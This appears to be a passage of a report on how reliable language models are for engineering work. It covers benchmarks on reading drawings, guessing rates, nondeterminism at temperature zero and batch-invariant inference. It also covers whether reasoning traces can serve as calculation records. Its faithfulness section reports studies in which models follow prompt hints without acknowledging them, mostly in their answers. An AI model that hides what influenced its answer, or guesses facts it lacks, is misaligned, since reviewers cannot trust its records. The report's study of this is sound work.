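The comparison with an expert is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that, on the rigid mechanisms, the best model exposed about as many mistakes in their task descriptions and reference solutions as it made. This gives some support to Eremenko's argument that people make errors too. It also means reference solutions need checking before anyone uses them to judge a model.

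### Reading drawings and tolerances

All those tests described the geometry in words, but much of industry keeps it in drawings. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on complete engineering sheets, including 45 mechanical drawings with 174 questions. An answer counted only if every essential part was correct. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 58.8% of the mechanical questions correctly.

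In a sample of errors, 47% came from getting relations wrong, such as which feature in one view corresponds to which in another, or which datum (reference surface) a dimension starts from. Another 23% came from the final reasoning or calculation, 17% from attaching a number, symbol or other detail to the wrong object, and 12% from misreading such a detail. A model could therefore read ± 0.010 mm correctly but apply it to the wrong dimension, and a reviewer who only checked that the value appears on the drawing would miss the error.

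Enlarged views can help models read drawings. When Li and colleagues gave four models the full sheet plus four overlapping enlargements, average accuracy across mechanical, architectural and transport drawings rose from 36% to 49%. But when the models chose up to two regions to reread, their accuracy on mechanical drawings fell from 44% to 36%, possibly because they enlarged the wrong view and missed the one they needed.

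Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechVQA*, tested reading and spatial reasoning separately on a larger set of 3,281 mechanical drawings. Gemini 3 Pro answered 88% of questions about dimensions and annotations correctly, but only 58% of those that required matching several views. A small model they trained on such drawings scored higher, at 91% and 64%, but was still weaker at matching views. *Enginuity* (2026) found a similar gap in diagrams from US military manuals, where models located components far better than they described them or reasoned about them.

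The *MechVQA* scores may be too high. For many questions, Kou and colleagues took the majority answer of several strong models as correct and discarded questions without a clear majority. Discarding those questions removes some of the hardest ones, and if the models share a misreading, it becomes the reference answer. Li and colleagues had people with engineering backgrounds check every answer against its drawing, so their lower scores are probably more accurate. Those scores may be too low, however, because they told models not to describe their reasoning and gave them no tools for zooming in.

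There is less evidence on geometric tolerances, which limit a feature's form or position, for example by requiring a surface to be flat to within 0.005 mm or a hole to be square to a datum. To read one, a model must recognise the symbol, the value and any datum, then find that datum in the views. Neither set of results has a separate category for geometric tolerances. The 88% for dimensions and annotations is probably too high for them, because they also depend on the relations between features that models most often get wrong.

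### Guessing when a fact is missing

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

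The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about material properties. At a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so about 24 of its 84 answers are wrong, more than a quarter. At 4%, it gives one or two wrong answers in about 62, or roughly 3%. A model that never answered would score 0%, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers. The test isn't specific to engineering, and rates for material data could be higher or lower.

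When a language model guesses a material property or a value from a standard, the error can be hard to notice because the tables contain many similar entries. The aluminium alloy 6061 has a typical yield strength of about 276 MPa in the T6 condition and about 145 MPa in T4. An engineer given the T6 figure for T4 stock would overestimate its strength by 90%, and the number would look familiar. In ISO 286, the international standard for fits, tolerance grade IT7 allows 0.021 mm for sizes above 18 mm and up to 30 mm, and 0.025 mm for the next range up. A 30 mm shaft belongs to the lower range, but 0.025 mm would look plausible enough that an engineer might not check the standard, as they would have if the model had declined to answer.

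The model with the best design score may not be the most reliable source of facts. Claude Opus 5.5 outscored Gemini 4 Argon on *PLE* by about seven points but had a guessing rate more than ten times as high. For a task that depends on recalling properties or clauses, the higher guessing rate could matter more than the design score.

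## Whether the same question gets the same answer

An engineer could catch some guessed values by asking the same question twice, if the model guessed differently each time. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same question should get the same answer, right or wrong. In practice the answers often differ, and many current models don't let users set the temperature.

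### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Models do their arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose that it keeps three significant digits, and that the score for ± 0.010 mm is the sum of 12.0, 0.04, 0.04 and −10.0, which is exactly 2.08. Adding from left to right, 12.0 + 0.04 = 12.04, which rounds to 12.0, and the other 0.04 disappears in the same way. Adding in pairs preserves one of them:

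left to right: ((12.0 + 0.04) + 0.04) − 10.0 = 12.0 − 10.0 = 2.00

in pairs: (12.0 + 0.04) + (0.04 − 10.0) = 12.0 − 9.96 = 2.04

If ± 0.030 mm has a score of 2.02, the model writes ± 0.030 mm when the processor adds from left to right and ± 0.010 mm when it adds in pairs. Real discrepancies are usually much smaller. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that most of them don't change which token ranks first, and that they matter when two candidates have almost equal probability. But a long answer contains many near-ties, and once one token changes, the model generates everything after it from different text.

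The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *CoRun* using a processor with two computing units. When only one request is waiting, the software keeps both units busy by splitting the request's numbers between them, so the numbers are added in pairs. When four requests are waiting, each unit takes whole requests and adds the numbers in each from left to right. The tolerance a model gives for a housing can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

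Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article, attributes differing answers from language models to the way servers group requests into batches. The server computes each batch repeatably, but a user's result can change with the other requests in the batch, which the user doesn't control. The article rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from thousands of parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order inside the processor. The company repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got identical results every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of variation.

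Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

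Both birthplaces are correct, so that first difference did no harm, but other differences do. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that in models that reason before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. Changing the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs) also changed the responses. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the variation appears in both the wording and the final answers that software extracts from the text.

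### Settings and versions that users don't control

Some suppliers have removed the temperature setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepted only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many suppliers' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, version 1.0 of its Python software, released on 20 August 2026, dropped all three.

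With such models, random sampling adds to the variation from rounding, and each cause has its own remedy. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), fixing the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) makes the random picks repeatable. The arithmetic can still vary between runs.

Suppliers also change the systems they run under the same model name. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*, describes a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice when changes on OpenAI's side might have affected determinism. Engineers can't use the fingerprint to restore the earlier version.

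Dated versions, which suppliers call snapshots, are a better safeguard while they last. Anthropic retired one version of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its name, and requests to it now return an error. OpenAI lists 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for its GPT-5.4 nano snapshot of 17 March 2026. Many precision parts stay in production far longer than that. To rerun a model's work in ten years, a manufacturer would have to keep its own copy of an open-weight model, along with the software and hardware that ran it.

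### What batch-invariant computation fixes and costs

Batch-invariant computation adds the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. In the example above, the processor would always add in pairs, even when adding from left to right would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers, to work this way. It then repeated the Feynman test, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

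Batch-invariant software is slower because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. The improved version therefore took about 61.5% longer than normal and handled about 38% fewer requests per second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly gives the 61.5% as the loss of throughput. It puts the overhead at about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, which adopted and sped up the method.

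Later measurements showed larger slowdowns in the worst cases. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama 3 models with SGLang's deterministic mode. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM, another open-source serving program. In one of their tests, the time to generate a token for each of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

Zhao and colleagues cut this to 32.6 milliseconds by holding the batch size constant instead of the arithmetic. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. They prove that other users' requests can't change the output, and they checked this on 32 prompts for each of three models. The check covered at most eight tokens per prompt, whereas the Feynman answers diverged only at the 103rd token. But they also compared the tokens' probabilities,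 which matched exactly, and a rounding difference should show up there before it changes a word.

The method suits a busy server. With a single request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than batch-invariant computation, so a small design office might gain nothing from it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another option, which generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a fixed calculation and goes back if they differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers require the extra work, so an engineering company could reserve the checks for runs that go into a design record.

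vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for that program's deterministic mode, still labels the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have tested. All are models that a company can run itself. Users of a closed model have to rely on the supplier to offer something similar.

Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version, number format and the way the model is divided among GPUs from the guarantee. It also applies only to identical input, so a reworded question, or a prompt that includes today's date, may get a different answer.

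*Stochastic CHAOS*, subtitled "Why Deterministic Inference Kills", opposes deterministic generation altogether. A narrower version of the objection seems right for engineers. If ± 0.010 mm scores 2.04 and ± 0.030 mm scores 2.02, a deterministic server will return ± 0.010 mm every time, whereas variation between runs would reveal that the two answers were almost equally likely.

### Which kind of sameness an engineer needs

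Word-for-word agreement is the strictest standard, and for most engineering purposes it is stricter than necessary. Two runs can also agree on a numerical result, on a design or only on a verdict. Suppose one run gives the tolerances in the drawings (± 0.010 mm for the housing, ± 0.005 mm each for the bearing and spacer), finds a worst-case gap of 0.030–0.070 mm and passes the design. A second run could differ from it in several ways:

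| Second run | Text | Gap | Design | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same figures in other words | differs | same | same | same |
| Same tolerances, root-sum-square method | differs | differs | same | same |
| Housing ± 0.008 mm, spacer ± 0.007 mm | differs | same | differs | same |
| Housing ± 0.014 mm | differs | differs | differs | same |
| Housing ± 0.030 mm | differs | differs | differs | differs |

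An engineer who compared only the verdicts would not notice any inconsistency until the last row. EngDesign's robustness ratio has the same limitation, since a model could pass a task three times with three different designs.

A calculation in a design record needs to give the same number from the same inputs and method, at least to the last digit on the drawing. For a part released for manufacture, every dimension, tolerance and material needs to be the same in each run, because otherwise two suppliers working from different runs could make different parts. During early concept work, variation between designs is harmless and often useful, provided that checking the same design always gives the same result. Identical text matters mainly to auditors, because a rerun that reproduces the logged output exactly is good evidence that the log describes what actually ran.

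### Stable wrong answers

None of this helps if the model repeats the same mistake. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) of Duke University tested how often that happens. They took 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test of electricity and magnetism. They sent each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as a screenshot 100 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and with no memory of earlier attempts. The model had to answer with a single letter from A to E.

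| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Correct answers | 1,525 of 2,000 (76.25%) | 1,485 of 2,600 (57.12%) |
| Questions right in all 100 trials | 11 | 11 |
| Questions never right | 3 | 2 |

On two of the three mechanics questions that it never got right, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times. It answered three more mechanics questions correctly 98 times in 100. On the remaining three, it was right about 44% of the time on average, and its answers to some questions split almost evenly between two options. On one electricity question, it chose one wrong option 87 times and never chose the right one.

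Taking the most common answer across runs, a standard remedy for variation, would have helped little. It would have corrected the occasional errors on the three questions the model got right 98% of the time, but not the errors on the three it never got right. A vote over 100 runs would have scored between 14 and 17 out of 20 (70% to 85%), depending on which answers were most common on the three mixed questions, compared with an average of 76% for a single run.

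The questions test physical understanding, so the percentages don't carry over to design work. GPT-5.1 saw only screenshots, so some of its errors may come from misread diagrams. It also had no room to show any working in its answer. The model is several versions behind OpenAI's current ones. Newer models may make fewer stable mistakes, but asking again still wouldn't reveal the ones that remain.

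### How well students caught the mistakes

Deutsch and Oca then showed four of GPT-5.1's solutions to 38 engineering students. Each solution gave an option and a short justification, and the students had to judge whether it was correct, without using AI. Two were wrong, and the researchers had chosen both from questions where the model picked the same wrong option in most of its trials. (They call these answers hallucinations, though a mistake in physics need not contain anything invented.)

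The students accepted the wrong mechanics solution twice and the wrong electricity solution 4 times, a total of 6 out of 76 judgements (7.9%). They rejected the correct mechanics solution 4 times and the correct electricity solution 12 times, a total of 16 out of 76 (21.1%). They were therefore better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. The paper's discussion section reports this correctly, but one sentence in its results section states the opposite.

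So the students caught more than nine in ten errors of a kind that repetition would mostly have missed. That is encouraging, but they knew they were looking for mistakes, and half of the solutions were wrong. An engineer forty pages into a plausible report may be less alert and catch fewer errors.

False alarms would also matter more in practice. If only one solution in ten is wrong and reviewers err at the students' rates, about 1% of the solutions they accept will be wrong, down from 10% without review. But about two-thirds of the solutions they reject will be correct, and someone will have to spend time working out which ones.

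Most students reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong, including several who accepted a wrong solution. Students who used AI more frequently tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.025). Those who trusted their own ability to spot errors also scored somewhat lower, but that result could more easily be chance (−0.30, p = 0.066). Neither correlation is strong evidence, because the study included only 38 students from one university and scored them out of only four.

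### Different wording, different design

Two engineers with the same problem will rarely word it the same way, so Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, studied variation between rewordings as well as between runs. They had three models design software for a hospital billing system and a network of weather sensors, in the form of diagrams showing the program's components (classes) and the relations between them. They wrote each request in three ways, tried three styles of prompt, and repeated every combination ten times at a temperature of 0.5, which produced 540 diagrams.

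They summarised the variation in a stability index:

SI = 1 / (1 + σ²(prompt) + σ²(run))

The two σ² terms are the variances across rewordings and across runs, so an index of 1 means no measured variation. With plain prompts, ChatGPT 4o-mini scored 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.905 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.77. All three models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about their successors, but the three patterns of behaviour are still instructive.

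ChatGPT's answers were stable but often wrong. With plain prompts for the sensor network, it included only 22% of the ordinary classes in an expert's reference design, regardless of wording. Iftikhar and Rausch describe its errors as systematic rather than random. Claude was consistent when they repeated a prompt, but its answers changed with the wording, which an engineer who only repeated one prompt would have missed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra elements, its ordinary classes scored 0.63 for one wording of the sensor task and about 0.10 for each of the other two.

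Gemini varied across both runs and wordings, and Iftikhar and Rausch regard it as the least predictable of the three models, yet its index is higher than Claude's. The formula adds the two variances, so the index doesn't separate variation between runs from variation between wordings, which the experiment was meant to do. An index of 1 doesn't guarantee identical designs either. When the prompt included examples of good and bad designs, Claude's index rose to 1, but its scores for the three wordings of the sensor task still ranged from 0.38 to 0.53.

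### Following a fixed procedure

In *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, Kanagawa (2026) asked models to carry out a fixed algorithm without writing code. The task leaves no room for the differences in taste that partly explain why software designs vary. The algorithm, from Kanagawa's 1987 master's thesis, adjusts the settings of an industrial controller. It takes five measurements, looks each one up in a table, follows set rules about which table to use next and when to stop, and returns one correction. The models received the full specification and had to report their steps. A run passed only if both the sequence of steps and the numbers were correct.

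Six models and modes each ran four cases, and 9 of the 24 runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four cases and Gemini Flash failed all four. Many of the errors looked like small clerical slips. Microsoft's Copilot put 23.97% in the row for 25–30% instead of the row for 20–25%. A version of Gemini used row 22 of a table instead of row 21, which gave a correction of 25 instead of 20.

Some failures recurred in a second trial. Gemini Flash failed all four cases again. At the same point in the same case, ChatGPT again chose a category to which the measurement did not belong at all, but its stated reason changed. The first time, it ignored the zero in the table. The second time, it read the zero correctly and then wrote that the value was 1.0.

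Kanagawa concludes that the failures come from the way language models work and that more tests wouldn't change this conclusion, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. One model made no mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a defect in the whole technology. Four cases are also too few to show that this model is reliable, since a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each case right would pass all four about 41% of the time. The test does support the narrower conclusion that there is little reason to have a language model carry out this algorithm itself, since an ordinary program can run it without misreading a row.

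### What agreement between runs can show

When a question has one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is a simple and reliable warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same error on every run. In the Duke mechanics test, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in all 100 trials on 13 of the 20 questions, and 11 of those 13 answers were correct. Trusting only unanimous answers would have raised accuracy from 76% to about 85%, but left seven questions unanswered. The sample is small, but a 15% error rate after 100 identical answers is far too high for work with tight tolerances.

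Engineers can correct a machine tool's repeatable errors because the error measured at one position is a good guide to the error a millimetre away. A language model's error on one question may be a poor guide to its error on the next, so engineers can't tabulate corrections in advance for new questions. Claude's score, for example, fell from 0.63 to 0.10 when only the wording changed.

Agreement between repeated runs is limited evidence that an answer is right, and making the model deterministic removes even that. With a fixed seed and batch-invariant computation, a thousand runs agree because they are the same calculation. Repetition is informative only if something changes between runs, such as the seed, the wording or the model. Even changing the model may not be enough, because different models can leave out the same thing. A sensor network needs some way to notify other components when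 a reading changes. The expert's design used the Observer pattern, a standard arrangement for this, but none of the three models included it in any of the 270 sensor-network diagrams.

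## Whether written reasoning can serve as an engineering record

To check a tolerance, a reviewer can read the model's working, since even a thousand identical answers can't show that the tolerance is right. Most current models write out some working, and it often looks like the calculations that engineers sign and file. Engineering organisations decided what those calculations must contain long before language models existed.

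### What a calculation record must contain

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Design Analysis and Calculations* (1999) requires a calculation to include its purpose, methods, assumptions, inputs, references and units, in enough detail for a technically qualified person to check the result "without recourse to the originator". It also requires the name and version of any software. *Design Calculations*, a procedure from the US contractor SAIC Frederick, calls for the revision of each drawing, code and standard as well.

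For the bearing housing, a record would give the required gap of 0.025–0.075 mm, each size and tolerance with its drawing number and revision, the worst-case rule, the total of 0.020 mm and the resulting gap. A reviewer can then look up the inputs, decide whether the rule suits the job and repeat the calculation. The *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a form from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, similarly has the checker confirm that the data are accurate and complete, the methods suitable and correctly applied, and the results consistent with the inputs. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires the checker to be someone other than the original designer.

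None of these procedures requires designers to explain how they first thought of the answer. An engineer can guess a wall thickness from experience, do the calculation afterwards and still file a good record. The Oak Ridge test suits language models because a reviewer who asks a model to explain an old answer only gets more generated text.

### A derivation and a true account

A reasoning trace could be useful as a valid derivation, which leads from the inputs through stated rules to the result in steps that someone else can recompute. It could also be useful as a true account of how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and treats validity separately.

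A trace can be a valid derivation without being a true account of how the model reached its answer, and vice versa. For example, an engineer might mention in the prompt that the housing ought to pass. If the model reaches a pass because of that remark, then writes out a correct tolerance stack from the drawing, the derivation is valid but the trace gives a false account of where the answer came from. In another run, the model might correctly report that it assumed ± 0.030 mm because housings of this type usually have that tolerance. The derivation would still be useless, because the drawing has ± 0.010 mm.

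### How EngTrace checks the working

In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) tested language models' derivations on textbook problems from chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. They built 150 templates, each a short program that picks realistic values, writes the question, and computes every intermediate value and the answer. One template picks a mass and two spring stiffnesses, puts the springs in series or in parallel, and computes their combined stiffness and then the natural frequency. They generated 15 problems from each template, 2,250 in all. Eleven models answered each problem once without tools, giving 24,750 responses.

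An error in a template would spoil all 15 of its versions, so three experts reviewed each template and solved a version by hand. They also rejected all 20 faulty templates that the team had planted as a test. A panel of three language models had passed 147 of the 150 real templates, but most of the experts then rejected 15 of those, and the team had to revise them.

Programs do most of the scoring. A final answer counts as correct if it is within 0.2% of the true value or within one unit of the last digit shown, with some limits on coarse rounding. For intermediate values, a program searches the whole response for each expected number, to within 0.5% and allowing for a change of units. A language model from outside the tested families rules on the values that the search misses, which were 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model under test. The share of intermediate values that a response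 reaches is its coverage:

coverage = values reached / values expected

A third check uses the printed numbers to recompute every calculation it can parse. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the correct result is 0.95263. None of the checks covers the separate reasoning text that some models produce before they answer, so the scores apply only to the working shown to the user.

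The 0.2% margin for final answers is wide for precision work. On a 30 mm dimension, it is 0.060 mm, six times the housing's tolerance. Seventeen templates prescribed how to round the answer, and this stricter rule affected the results. The five best models gave 126 wrong answers in all, 38 of which were within 0.2% of the target but didn't have the required digits.

### Right answers with faulty working

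The results for five of the 11 models show how little the final answer reveals about the working:

| Model | Final-answer score | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Coverage | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 90% | 0.899 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 87% | 0.922 | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 72% | 0.892 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 51% | 0.892 | 23.2% |
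| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 31% | 0.812 | 14.7% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest final-answer score and gpt-oss-20b the lowest. The same two models also had the highest and lowest shares of templates solved in all 15 versions. If gpt-oss-20b's errors had been spread evenly over the problems, it would have solved all 15 versions of only about 4% of the templates (0.808¹⁵). It solved more than that, so its errors cluster on certain templates.

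DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have nearly identical final-answer scores, but Claude's correct answers were over 20 times as likely as DeepSeek's to contain a flagged calculation. Part of the difference comes from how much working each model shows. The check could parse 3.3 calculations in an average DeepSeek response, 5.3 in one from Claude and 10.2 in one from Qwen3. If errors were independent, Claude and Qwen3 would both get about 3% of their displayed calculations wrong, and DeepSeek about 0.2%. Qwen3 has the highest flag rate in the table mainly because it shows the most working, which is what a reviewer wants. A company that chose a model by its flag rate could therefore end up with one that omits steps.

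The flags are reliable. An engineering expert confirmed 171 of the 189 that they ruled on. But in a separate set of 300 responses, the arithmetic check combined with a language model that judged each step found only 36% of the steps that experts had marked as flawed in responses with correct answers. Nearly all of those flawed steps were calculation slips. They didn't make the final answer wrong, but another engineer might take an incorrect intermediate value from the file and use it elsewhere.

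Recomputing can also show where an answer went wrong. When Qwen3 estimated the viscosity of a gas, it divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The quotient is about 6.763 × 10¹³, which a reader would probably have noticed is far too large for a viscosity. The number Qwen3 wrote is plausible for a gas but is three times the correct viscosity. Wrong answers usually contain a lot of correct work. Those from the four lowest-scoring models contained 46% to 59% of the expected intermediate values, compared with at most 17.5% by chance.

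A low coverage score is weaker evidence of a fault, because a response that takes a valid shortcut loses credit for the steps it skips. In one fluid mechanics problem, a correct and complete derivation scored one-third.

### Extra reasoning, equations and an interpreter

Gull and colleagues then tried three kinds of help on a smaller set of up to 450 problems. They turned on reasoning for models that don't reason by default, supplied the governing equations, or offered a Python interpreter.

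| Help | Model | Final-answer score | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 0.951 → 0.997 | 11.7% → 2.7% |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 → 0.964 | 12.5% → 6.7% |
| Reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.884 → 0.898 | 8.6% → 7.5% |
| Equations | gpt-oss-20b | 0.810 → 0.878 | 16.5% → 17.9% |
| Equations | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.853 → 0.837 | 12.3% → 16.1% |
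| Equations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.980 → 0.989 | 14.6% → 13.3% |
| Interpreter | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 → 0.859 | 12.5% → 9.4% |
| Interpreter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.982 → 0.992 | 13.6% → 12.8% |

Reasoning helped the two GPT models most, improving both their answers and the working they showed. Equations raised only the weakest model's score, partly because fewer of its responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. All three models showed more of the expected intermediate values when given the equations, so supplying equations may be worthwhile for the engineering record even when the answer doesn't change.

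Giving the models an interpreter made little difference to their scores. Claude Sonnet 5 had little room to improve. GPT-5.4 mini had plenty, and most of its errors were calculation slips, but it used the interpreter on only 18% of the problems. Requiring a model to use the interpreter could therefore have a much larger effect than offering it did.

### Why textbook errors differ from design errors

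Experts read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and attributed 87 (64%) to calculation errors. In EngDesign, arithmetic errors made up at most 9% of the error labels, and missing knowledge and broken constraints made up most of the rest.

The labelling method doesn't explain the difference. EngTrace's experts labelled each faulty answer by its most fundamental error, with calculation errors ranked last. An answer with both a wrong formula and a calculation error therefore counted as a formula error, so the method would tend to understate calculation errors.

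The difference in tasks is a better explanation. An EngTrace problem has one answer and a known method for finding it, and the question often names the equation. The viscosity question gave the formula and every value in it, leaving little to get wrong except the calculation. *Toward Engineering AGI* set open problems in which the model had to choose the method and meet several requirements at once. EngTrace's results shift the same way as its problems get harder. Calculation accounted for 88% of the experts' readings on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones, while wrong formulas and principles rose from 3% to 28%.

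The models and settings probably contributed too. EngTrace tested newer models, which know more, and the experts read answers that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B produced without reasoning, which leads to more slips. Whatever the cause, redoing the calculations would catch far more of the errors in these textbook problems than in EngDesign's tasks.

### Whether a trace reveals what influenced the answer

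Most experiments on faithfulness use hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint influenced the answer and check whether the trace mentions the hint. An engineer who writes "I think the housing is ± 0.030 mm" in a prompt gives the model a similar hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did. When the hint was a suggestion that invited agreement,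 as the engineer's remark would, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

Models acknowledge a hint much more often in the thinking text they write before answering than in the answer itself. *Lie to Me* found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Only the thinking text acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of them, only the answer did in 0.5%, neither did in 11.8%, and both did in the remaining 32% or so. A company that files the answer and discards the thinking text would lose most of the acknowledgements.

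The figures don't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. An answer is shorter than the thinking behind it and leaves out many things, and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary run-to-run variation, in which case there was no influence to report.

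*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to a good argument for the suggested option, which the trace might then reproduce accurately. This is a fair objection to treating every trace that omits a hint as false, but an engineer would still want to know that the argument began with somebody's guess about the housing. Young also describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In design work, a helpful hint could be a figure from an earlier report, and the record would then lack the figure's source.

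Other researchers compare the trace with signals from inside the model. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine open-weight models had settled on an answer and compared that with when the trace reached it. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model went on reasoning after it had settled. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) cites an average alignment of 61.9% from a study of this type, and warns that faithfulness scores change if researchers count only correct answers. Reasoning written after the model has settled doesn't make a derivation wrong, since engineers also sometimes decide first and justify later. But a reviewer shouldn't take a page of weighing alternatives as evidence that the model was still undecided.

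Written reasoning may be a more faithful record when the calculation is long. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that earlier work found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. A model may be able to guess the verdict on three parts, but it would probably have to write out the steps for thirty.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, a person may not be able to rely on that reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. In one version, they shuffled the words in a tenth of the sentences in each training solution. On the hardest problems, the model trained this way got 60.1% of answers right, about the same as a model trained on clean solutions (58.0%), but none of its reasoning traces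 was a valid derivation. These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and learned only this task, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

### Checking a derivation on its own merits

An engineer could reply that this doesn't matter, because a record doesn't have to describe how the model actually reached its result. If the inputs have sources, the rule is right and the arithmetic is correct, the derivation is good however the model came to write it. Reviewers already treat a colleague's calculation this way.

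In a test directly relevant to this reply, Gull and colleagues took 60 sound responses and misstated one rule, criterion or formula in each, without changing any digits. For example, the hydraulic radius of water flowing in a channel is the cross-sectional area A divided by the wetted perimeter P, but the altered step gave R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The formula is inverted, but the result is correct because the calculation still divides the area by the perimeter.

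EngTrace's deterministic checks caught none of the 60 wrong rules. Grok 4.6 labelled 22 of them as errors, GPT-5 labelled 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 8, while a fourth model caught 16 of the 51 it judged. All four models were given the correct solution. They were much better at noticing wrong numbers, catching 43 to 52 of 60 altered digits, and none marked an unaltered step as wrong.

The test is deliberately hard, and a part made from any of those 60 calculations would still be sound. The danger comes when someone reuses the rule named in the trace. In the housing example, a trace might contain the label "root-sum-square" followed by 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.020 mm, which is the correct worst-case sum. An engineer who later applied root-sum-square to a wider housing tolerance of ± 0.020 mm would pass a design that the worst-case method rejects.

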